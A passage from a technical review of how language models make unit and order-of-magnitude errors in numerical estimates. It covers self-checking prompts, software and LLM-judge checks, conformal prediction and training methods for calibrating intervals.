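| Formula or method | 13.4% |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% |
| Wrong parameters | 4.7% |
| Units | 0.0% |

The zero may be partly due to classification, because the scoring guide has a single category called "unit or rounding error" and some unit mistakes may be in the first row. The benchmark is also weak evidence about large errors, because an answer had to match the calculator's display exactly. A body mass index of 31.8 counts as wrong if the display shows 31.9. The largest error among the paper's worked examples is the sevenfold one on the LED question.

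*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark of condensed-matter physics problems, sorts the mistakes of 17 language models by type. Each made 0 to 6 unit or dimension errors and 123 to 325 errors from misusing a concept or physical model. A perfect unit checker would have removed at most one or two percent of the mistakes.

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) had ten small open models (7 to 21 billion parameters) find figures in US company filings and quote the line each figure came from. Software then checked whether the quoted line was on the page and contained the figure. Among the wrong answers that passed this check, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit. That is about 540 answers, or 6% of all the answerable questions the models attempted.

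The contrast probably comes from where the unit appears. Everyday questions usually put it next to the number. In a filing, the words "in millions" may be at the top of a table, away from the figure, so a model that copies the digits must also apply the scale. Missing labels explain few of the errors. When Nandula left out 30 questions whose page didn't state a scale, the share of scale and unit errors fell only to 54%. Frontier models may do better than these small ones.

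Models also make order-of-magnitude errors when converting units. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes models of around 35 billion parameters that find the right values in a financial statement but misplace the decimal point when converting them to units of 10,000 yuan. One answered −1,936.82 when the correct figure was −19,368.16. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a Mistral model still had 301 unit-conversion errors after the graders allowed for unusual formatting. Of these, 265 were off by exactly a power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. Such errors would result if the model counted in a smaller unit, such as millimetres, and reported the count as if it were in a larger one.

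Some apparent power-of-ten errors come from the grading, not the model. The same study had three versions of Qwen 3.5 write numbers in scientific notation. Strict grading marked only 15% to 35% of the answers correct. When the grading allowed for formatting, that rose to between 89% and 99%, and only two answers out of 3,000 were off by an exact power of ten. Fortuna and Bertalanič's software also misread some answers written as a number times a power of ten at first, so they replaced it and rescored every answer.

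Nobody seems to have counted errors on Fermi problems by cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič tell models in one prompt that a dropped or extra factor of ten is "the most common failure", but their paper has no figures to support this.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

The most direct evidence on self-checking comes from the same two researchers, who tried several prompts on small open-weight models answering realFP questions. In the self-revision test, they showed each copy of a model its previous answer and asked it to look for a concrete mistake in the units, the powers of ten, the arithmetic or the size of a factor, and to keep its answer if it found none. After two rounds, the error of the combined answers fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude (95% interval 0.015 to 0.043), or a factor of 1.07. The average error was about two orders of magnitude.

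The models did revise their answers. Disagreement among the copies nearly doubled, as described earlier, so many answers must have changed without getting closer to the truth. Either order-of-magnitude mistakes are rare on these questions or the models cannot find them, and the experiment doesn't show which. The prompt was also confusing, because it referred to teammates' estimates that the model could not see.

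A second prompt had the model list factors and check that their units cancel, and a calculator then multiplied them. In teams of different models, this raised the error by 0.540 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3.5, compared with the ordinary prompt. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that exact arithmetic doesn't help when the factors are wrong, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong intuition.

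That explanation is plausible, but the result isn't good evidence against unit checks. The ordinary prompt already told models to track their units, so the comparison mostly tested the calculator. The required format also put the unit check too late to help. The model had to list its factors as bare numbers and give its answer before showing that the units cancel, so any mistake it found then was already in the answer. The calculator had no units to check.

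Adding a list of reference values to this prompt, such as the world's population, the density of steel and the number of seconds in a year, raised the error by a further 0.279 orders of magnitude. The list was the same for every question, so most of it was irrelevant to any particular one. A reference value for the factor in doubt might help, but someone would have to know which factor that was.

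The revised prompt described earlier, which reduced the error by 0.20 orders of magnitude in six models, is more encouraging. The original prompt asks only for a step-by-step estimate. Because the new wording combines decomposition with a warning about units and powers of ten, the improvement could come from either. It was also concentrated in weaker models:

| Model | Change in error (orders of magnitude) |
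|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.06 |

The last three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Stronger models may already break problems down and track units without a reminder.

Fortuna and Bertalanič came closer to testing bounds, independent checks and reference values when they gave each model in a five-model team a different method. One method starts from a similar quantity of known size, one brackets the answer between two bounds, and one works backwards from the units. A fourth allows only factors the model can defend, then checks the answer by an independent method. The fifth is the revised prompt itself. Together, the methods reduced the team's error by 0.104 orders of magnitude, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number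 of prompts tested. Because the teams mixed all five methods, the result doesn't show which ones helped.

Renda and colleagues put blunt warnings in one of their prompts. One warning gives the example of a company that has raised 3.5 million dollars, which in millions is "3.5, NOT 3500000!" In another, they tell the model not to enter 30 as the lognormal parameter for a median of 30 dollars, and to convert the parameter back and compare. They got similar results when they asked for percentiles without either warning, but the two prompts differ in other ways too, so the effect of the warnings alone is unknown. Llama 3.1 8B still misread units despite the warnings.

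Unit mistakes may be harder for a model to notice than arithmetic ones. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mistakes in the middle of models' reasoning and had them continue. Models often checked their work or backtracked after an arithmetic mistake, while unit mistakes frequently carried through to the answer. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, accepted a wrong intermediate value, converted it into another unit and reported 9,600 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. The paper advises caution about the unit results because many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

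### Checks run by software

Software applies a check consistently, but only to what its rules cover. Nandula's quote checker compares digits, so a figure in millions passes even if the model reports it in thousands. Nandula suggests that a stronger checker could also require models to quote the column heading and the statement of units, then verify how they relate to the figure.

Sending failed answers back to the model did not reduce the number of wrong answers that passed the checker, and significantly increased it for four of the ten models. For Phi-4, 16 of 177 retried answers became wrong answers that passed. A model can satisfy the checker by finding some line that contains its wrong figure. By contrast, switching on GLM-4.6V-Flash's reasoning mode cut wrong answers that passed from 110 to 61 per 1,000 answers, and raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high cut them from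 112 to 56. These counts cover every kind of passing error, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from fewer scale and unit errors.

For a retry to be more useful, the model might need feedback on what the number means. In an example from *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026), a model copied a revenue figure correctly but missed the label "in millions". It got the scale right on its second attempt, after another model had judged its first. One example doesn't show how often this works.

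The best evidence for plausibility checks in software comes from physics. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) uses models to read experimental limits from published graphs. The repository needs a particle's coupling, a number that measures how strongly it interacts with electrons, but one graph shows the square of the coupling. Sometimes the model and the software both took the square root, and sometimes neither did, which made correct readings wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. A dimension check cannot catch this error because the coupling and its square are both pure numbers.

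The researchers changed the process so that the model returns the values as plotted and names the quantity, and the software does every conversion once. The error on that graph then fell to 0.04 orders of magnitude. The model may still convert values without reporting it, so the software also checks whether their size is plausible for the named quantity. Squaring very small numbers makes them much smaller, which puts them well outside the expected range. This check flagged three papers, whose final errors were 0.13, 0.2 and 3.4 orders of magnitude. The largest error came from misreading the graph, not from conversion.

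This works because physicists know in advance roughly how large such couplings can be. Where no such range exists, software needs the correct number from another source. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a program that compares the quantities in a summary with those in its source text. The program converts both to standard units, reports a unit error if the dimensions differ and a scale error if the orders of magnitude differ, and accepts values within 1% of each other. It doesn't use a language model for the check. It could catch the 3,500,000 in place of 3.5 million, but only if the source text gave the figure.

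Without a source, a number can still be checked against related numbers. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) changed one figure in the accounts of large US companies, mostly by 0.5% to 20%, and tested a program that checks 15 accounting rules, such as that assets equal liabilities plus equity. The program raised no false alarms and caught 53% of the errors. With the strictest tolerance, it caught small and large errors about equally often, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the changed figure. It would therefore presumably catch only about half of tenfold errors.

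Extending the program to 30 rules raised detection to 100%, but the program then also flagged every correct set of accounts. The extra rules compare totals with only some of their components, because the simplified accounts omit the rest. Investment spending, for example, can differ from the total cash flow from investing by more than 1,000%. Even a program that ignored discrepancies smaller than tenfold would raise some false alarms with these rules.

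### Models judging a given number

Panda also gave the accounts to 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, along with a checklist of relationships to examine. Nine of the 14 flagged 95% to 100% of the correct accounts as wrong. Most of these nine also caught every planted error, but a model that flags nearly everything would do so without telling good accounts from bad. Only Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, raised no false alarms. It caught every error at first, but odd decimals had made some of the changed figures easy to spot. After Panda rounded those figures to match the rest of the accounts, it caught only 79%.

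The false alarms mostly came from correct arithmetic on incomplete data. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up cash, receivables and inventory, got 18.2 billion dollars, and flagged the reported current assets of 35.0 billion. The simplified accounts left out the other current assets. A model that looked only for tenfold discrepancies would not have flagged this, since the two figures differ by less than a factor of two. The checklist probably also encouraged the alarms. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models rarely misjudged error-free statements in its tests.

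For errors of a full order of magnitude, the clearest results come from medicine. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working with simulated patient files and planted a single mistake in each copy. In some, a potassium or magnesium dose became ten times too high or too low. In others, a number stayed the same but its unit changed, for instance from milliequivalents to milligrams. For potassium, that cuts the dose by a factor of about 39. Six open-weight models then judged each record, as did a rule-based program. When the models saw everything the agent had done and every response from the patient file, the detection rates were:

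| Planted mistake | Cases | Program | Models, on average | Majority of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Unit changed, number kept | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the file | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |

The program caught every tenfold dose because it had a rule for the correct dose, but its rules evidently didn't cover most of the changed units. The models were nearly perfect on units, which suggests the two kinds of check complement each other. Across all eight types of mistake in the study, the program caught 71%, a majority of the models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

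MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted for medicine, made all of the most dangerous misses. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other model missed any. Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, did better overall.

A model can notice a discrepancy and still judge a record safe, as the last row of the table shows. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts that had wrongly passed a record as safe, and in nine of them the model acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's file. A model may also change a suspicious number without flagging it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a model given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to another value.

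The models raised more false alarms when they were given less of the record. They flagged about 6% of correct cases when given the full record, around 40% when given the agent's actions without the responses from the patient file, and 56% when given only the final answer. The last figure suggests that a model told to look for mistakes will report many when it has little information, as Panda's models did. It doesn't measure how well models recognize an implausible dose, because the final answers didn't reveal the planted dose and unit mistakes.

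How likely a warning is to be right also depends on how common mistakes are. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the best model's warnings would be right if 1% of records contained a mistake, and 63% would be right if 5% did. Large errors are far more common on Fermi problems. Even the most accurate model in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, gpt-oss-20b, was off by more than a factor of 100 on about 30% of its answers. At that error rate, about 93% of warnings would be right from a judge with the same detection and false-alarm rates as Ghafouri's best model.

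A judge of Fermi estimates would probably not match those rates, because it has no patient file to consult and must compare the estimate with its own sense of how large things are. Models have some sense of this. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) could read the size of a number from the activations of small open models to within about 2% in simple text and 19% in scientific papers. But the same models picked the larger of two numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580 only 50% to 70% of the time.

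Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* that models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m largely by combining separate cues from the number and the unit, rather than only by converting both to a common scale. The models were least accurate when the two quantities were close. Both studies found trouble with close comparisons, so neither suggests that a model would overlook a thousandfold difference between an estimate and a value it knows.

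The harder problem is that the judge may lack the correct value or use the same wrong one. Different models often make similar errors on the same question, as described in the previous section. A judge that also uses 4 billion tonnes for the world's output of concrete would accept the Grand Canyon estimate.

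## Correcting the intervals after the fact

Coverage is easier to correct than error tracking. Anyone can measure how far a model's intervals fall short on questions with known answers, then widen its later intervals to match. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how much to widen them, with a guarantee about average coverage.

### Conformal prediction on ten questions

One of the invented models in the first section tracked its errors well, but its 90% intervals were four times too narrow, so they contained the true value on only two of ten questions. Those ten questions can serve as a calibration set.

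| Question | Absolute log error | Stated log width | Shortfall on each side | Error divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
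| 10 | 3.00 | 1.75 | 2.125 | 1.7 |

The shortfall is how far the nearer bound would have to move, in orders of magnitude, to reach the true value. It is negative if the interval already contains that value. The next step is to sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest and pick the one in position k, where n is the number of calibration questions and 1 − α is the nominal level:

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

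k is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 rounded up to 10, so the correction is the largest shortfall, 2.125. This widens every later interval by 2.125 orders of magnitude at each end.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If a new question comes from the same source as the ten calibration questions, its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the 11. It has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the other ten, so the widened interval has at least a 10 in 11 chance, or about 91%, of containing the true value. This holds however the model produced its intervals and however bad they were. But a 99% level requires at least 99 calibration questions, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

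### FermiEval: the same addition for every question

Epstein and colleagues apply this method to the exponents in FermiEval. If the correction is 2, an interval from 10⁵ to 10⁷ becomes 10³ to 10⁹, so each bound moves by a factor of 100. Coverage came close to the nominal level for all three commercial models, and the interval scores (lower is better) improved at every level. Averaged over the models, they were:

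| Nominal level | Stated intervals | Corrected intervals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% reduction in the abstract matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone, at the 99% level. For that model, the corrected intervals also scored better than the ones from token probabilities at all three levels, for example 109 against 191 at 99%.

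The improvement at 99% looks less impressive when compared with simply giving the range 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ for every question. Every answer in FermiEval lies in that range, so this method would score exactly 200. All three models' stated 99% intervals scored worse than that. The corrected intervals scored better, at 109 to 125, but not by a huge margin.

Epstein and colleagues don't report how wide the corrected intervals are, but the width can be bounded using GPT-4o-mini's scores. The correction moves each end of an interval outward by q orders of magnitude, which widens the interval by 2q and shortens a miss by at most q. At the 90% level, 37% of the stated intervals missed, and each order of magnitude of a miss adds 20 points to the score, so the correction can lower the average score by at most 20 × 0.37q − 2q = 5.4q. The average fell by 7.1, so q was at least 1.3, and because all the exponents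 are whole numbers, it was at least 2. It was also at most 10, because the corrected score of 20.8 includes the added width of 2q. The 90% intervals therefore became at least four orders of magnitude wider. At the 99% level, the same calculation puts q between 2 and 54.

At high levels, the correction depends largely on a few very bad answers. If all 500 training questions are used for calibration, k is 496 at the 99% level, so the fifth-largest shortfall determines how much every interval is widened. Some of the largest shortfalls may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is badly wrong as often as realFP's seems to be, about 27 of the 500 answers are affected, and the correction widens the intervals partly to cover those errors.

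### Population statistics: scaling by the stated width

Hobor and colleagues widen intervals in proportion to their stated width, because their quantities range from percentages to values in the thousands. For each calibration question, they divide the absolute error by the width of the stated interval, as in the last column of the table above. They pick a value q̂ from the sorted ratios in the same way as before, and the corrected interval is

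estimate ± q̂ × stated width

On the ten invented questions, q̂ is 2.5, so scaling makes every interval five times as wide. For the Everest estimate of 9,700 metres, the fixed addition gives an interval from about 65 metres to 1,450 kilometres, while scaling gives one from about 5,500 to 17,200 metres. Scaling works much better here because the model's errors are small where its intervals are narrow.

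The study itself used the raw scale instead of logarithms. Scaling the intervals raised coverage from between 9% and 44% to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. Typically, q̂ was between 2 and 5, which made the corrected intervals four to ten times as wide as the stated ones, because q̂ multiplies the full stated width on each side of the estimate. The paper incorrectly describes them as two to five times as wide.

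Suppose a model estimates that 20% of a population has some trait and gives an interval of 17% to 23%. With a q̂ of 2, the corrected interval is 8% to 32%. With a q̂ of 5, it is −10% to 50%. Removing the impossible negative values leaves 0% to 50%, from which a reader learns little more than that at most half of the population has the trait.

The calibration sets were also very small. Each dataset has 100 questions, and 30% went to calibration, so each correction used at most 30. With 38 or fewer, the formula for a 95% level always picks the largest ratio, so a single question set the width of all the intervals in its group. Coverage then depends on which questions happen to be chosen for calibration. With 30 calibration questions, it averages about 97%, but one random calibration set in twenty would give a true coverage below about 90%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration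 questions per group, but a 95% guarantee requires at least 19.

### Why the order of the widths stays the same

Multiplying every log width by the same factor, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the order of the widths, so the rank correlation between width and error in the invented example stays at 0.70 after either correction. If a model gives all its intervals the same width, the corrected widths are also identical and don't distinguish a small error from a thousandfold one.

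The fixed addition also shrinks the relative differences between intervals. The model's stated log widths ran from 0.1 to 1.75, a ratio of 17.5. After adding 4.25 to each, they run from 4.35 to 6, a ratio of 1.4. Scaling preserves the ratio, but it relies on the stated widths being informative. One large error with a tiny interval produces a huge q̂, which greatly widens all the other intervals. Scaling also cannot widen an interval of zero width, which models could give in FermiEval by choosing the same exponent for both bounds.

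Correcting each topic separately can change which topics have the widest intervals. Hobor and colleagues fit one correction, q̂, per dataset, so if a model does worse on health questions than on salary questions, its health intervals widen more. The difference is useful information about error size, but it comes from the correct answers used to fit q̂. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal prediction is applied on top of an existing predictor, so good coverage afterwards doesn't show that the model can produce good intervals itself.

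### Average coverage and coverage on a particular question

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. A corrected 90% interval can contain the true value nearly always on easy questions and much less often on hard ones. Suppose a model's errors, measured in orders of magnitude, are typically ten times as large on the hard half of the questions as on the easy half, but all its stated intervals have the same width. If the errors follow bell curves, the corrected intervals contain 80% of the true values on the hard half and practically all of them on the easy half, where the intervals are about eight times as wide as they need to be for 90% coverage.

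Guaranteeing the right coverage for each kind of question requires more assumptions than guaranteeing it on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) puts intervals around the scores that guide a model's training. Its guarantee of average coverage needs only exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new one could trade places without changing the probabilities. For coverage at each input, the paper also assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones and that the true distribution has a single peak. The assumption about quantiles is close to assuming that the model already knows the size of its errors.

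Even average coverage fails if new questions are harder than the calibration set. If log errors follow a bell curve and the correction gives exactly 90% coverage, doubling the typical log error reduces coverage to 59%, and quadrupling it, to 32%. Each study drew its test and calibration questions from the same collections, so the results don't show how much coverage would fall on a user's own questions. Hobor and colleagues warn that their corrections may not carry over to other subpopulations. A new version of the model, a different prompt or a different reasoning setting could also invalidate a correction.

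### Quantiles of repeatedly elicited bounds

Epstein and colleagues derive another correction from their perception-tunnel hypothesis, the idea that each query gives the model access to only a random slice of its full distribution. The correction is to ask the model for the same 90% interval many times, then take the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds as the new endpoints.

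To see why this should work, suppose each slice contains 65% of the probability. A lower bound that cuts off 5% of the slice has 3.25% of the full distribution below it if the slice starts at the bottom, and 38.25% if it starts as high as possible. Every position between these is equally likely. The 5% quantile of the lower bounds is therefore at 3.25% + 0.05 × 35% = 5% of the full distribution, which is where the lower bound should be. The result is the same for any slice size, so the correction doesn't require knowing the size.

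Unlike conformal prediction, this method needs no answer key, and it can change how questions rank by interval width, because intervals widen most on questions where the bounds vary most. But it only recovers the model's full distribution. If that distribution is centred on 30 billion cells when the truth is 30 trillion, the corrected interval is centred there too. The evidence on repeated answers suggests that wrong centres are the main problem. The bounds also may not vary, particularly if they have to be whole-number exponents. Epstein and colleagues didn't test the method. High confidence levels also require many queries. For example, a 99% interval requires the 0.5% quantile of the lower bounds, which takes hundreds of queries per question.

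### Linear recalibration of the estimates

A correction can also move the estimates themselves. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line for each of their 15 models,

log₁₀(true value) ≈ a + b × average log₁₀(estimate)

on nine-tenths of the realFP questions, then applied it to the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every question had been in the held-out part. The error of a single answer fell by a median of 2.7%, and by 11.8% at most. Combining thirty answers and then recalibrating reduced it by 4.3%, compared with 1.5% from combining alone.

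Nearly all of this gain came from removing the overall bias. For example, halving every estimate improves a model whose estimates are on average twice as high as they should be. The variance of the errors specific to each question hardly changed, with a median increase of 0.5%. A correction that uses only the estimate can't avoid this. If a model answers 30 billion to two questions, and 30 billion is right for one and a thousand times too low for the other, the line moves both answers to the same new value. Applying the line to the bounds of an interval wouldn't help identify the bad answer either, because it multiplies every log width by the same b.

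### Training models on the size of their errors

Training can change which answers get wide intervals, but the reward has to depend on the size of the error. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for a correct answer and for a confidence score that matches the answer's chance of being correct. This reward ignores how far off a wrong answer is. The paper describes scoring a full distribution over possible answers as generally impractical for models that reason before they answer. Scoring the distribution takes less computation when a model writes a number directly. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* uses the digit probabilities to compute the probability that a number falls below a given threshold. It then estimates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores the full distribution, from only two random thresholds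 at a time.

*Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training on the interval score. It fine-tunes Mistral 7B with extra outputs for the quantiles of a price. Quantile regression's usual penalty for a lower and an upper quantile is the interval score up to a constant factor. On three datasets, the fine-tuned model produced better point estimates and better-calibrated distributions than traditional approaches, but these results don't show whether its widest distributions went with its largest errors.

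Three studies from 2026 examined error tracking more directly. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters) to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal or the price of an appliance from a description. The training used a second network, the critic, to predict each answer's reward. Because the reward fell as the error grew, the critic learned to predict the size of the error. The researchers kept the critic as a source of confidence scores.

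The researchers tested the scores by removing the least confident answers step by step and comparing the average error of the remaining answers with what a perfect ordering would achieve. The critic ordered the answers better than token probabilities or the models' stated confidence, including on kinds of questions absent from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples produced more accurate estimates, but the fine-tuned models' confidence signals tracked the errors poorly.

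This improves error tracking, but the errors are in grams and dollars, so a critic could do fairly well just by recognizing large meals. Also, one of the two reward formulas is nearly flat for large errors. It gives an error of 7.5 grams about 75% of the maximum reward and an error of 30 grams about 1%, so a critic trained on it could hardly distinguish an error of 30 grams from one of 3,000. The other formula, which subtracts the error, doesn't have this problem.

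Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained the spread of repeated answers instead. Qwen3-4B answered each question 12 times, and they rewarded each answer for how much it improved the CRPS of the whole set. If the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, the 8 earns more than the 3 even though it is further from 5, because it is the only answer above the true value. Rewarding each answer separately for a small squared error would push all the answers toward the same value.

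The questions were about program speed, program memory use and three molecular properties. After training, Park and colleagues rescaled the spread of each method's answers and then measured how far the coverage of the 90% intervals was from 90%. The average gap was 3 percentage points for the new reward, 15 for ordinary fine-tuning and 42 for the squared-error reward. The spread also followed the errors most closely with the new reward, though the paper shows this only in a chart.

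On the program-speed task, the share of questions with sampled answers on both sides of the true value rose from 37.7% to 53.6%, but on nearly half of the questions the answers were still all too high or all too low. The new reward also produced a worse CRPS than ordinary fine-tuning on that task (0.339 against 0.307). Park and colleagues trace this to a few hard cases where the answers were too tightly clustered. The new reward did slightly better when the worst 2% of cases were excluded, but those are the cases that matter to someone worried about thousandfold errors.

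The clearest measurements of whether a model's confidence tracks its error come from *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had gpt-oss-20b predict how much faster a GPU program would run than a reference version, by assigning probabilities to eight ranges of speedup on a logarithmic scale. They then measured how far the model departed from the ideal, in which average error falls steadily as confidence rises. The measure is 0 if error always falls and 1 if it always rises.

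The untrained model scored 0.22. Rewarding it only for picking the right range raised this to 0.52, so its confidence became a worse guide to its errors. Adding a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, lowered it to 0.05. Confidence was still badly calibrated in absolute terms, with its average gap from the actual hit rate falling only from 44 to about 34 percentage points. The average prediction error also rose under every reward, by 16% to 20%. The training thus improved the order of the uncertainties much more than their absolute level, which is roughly the opposite of what conformal prediction does.

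It is unknown whether any of this would work on Fermi problems. Each of these models learned a narrow task on which errors have a typical size, and Dhaliwal and colleagues had 16,000 to 27,000 training questions per task, compared with about 2,500 on all subjects in the Science Olympiad bank. For yes-or-no forecasts, fine-tuning isn't clearly better than using a separate calibrator. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a calibrator that reads the text of the question and outperforms fine-tuning. A similar calibrator for numerical intervals could widen them more on some questions than on others, unlike a fixed addition or a fixed factor.
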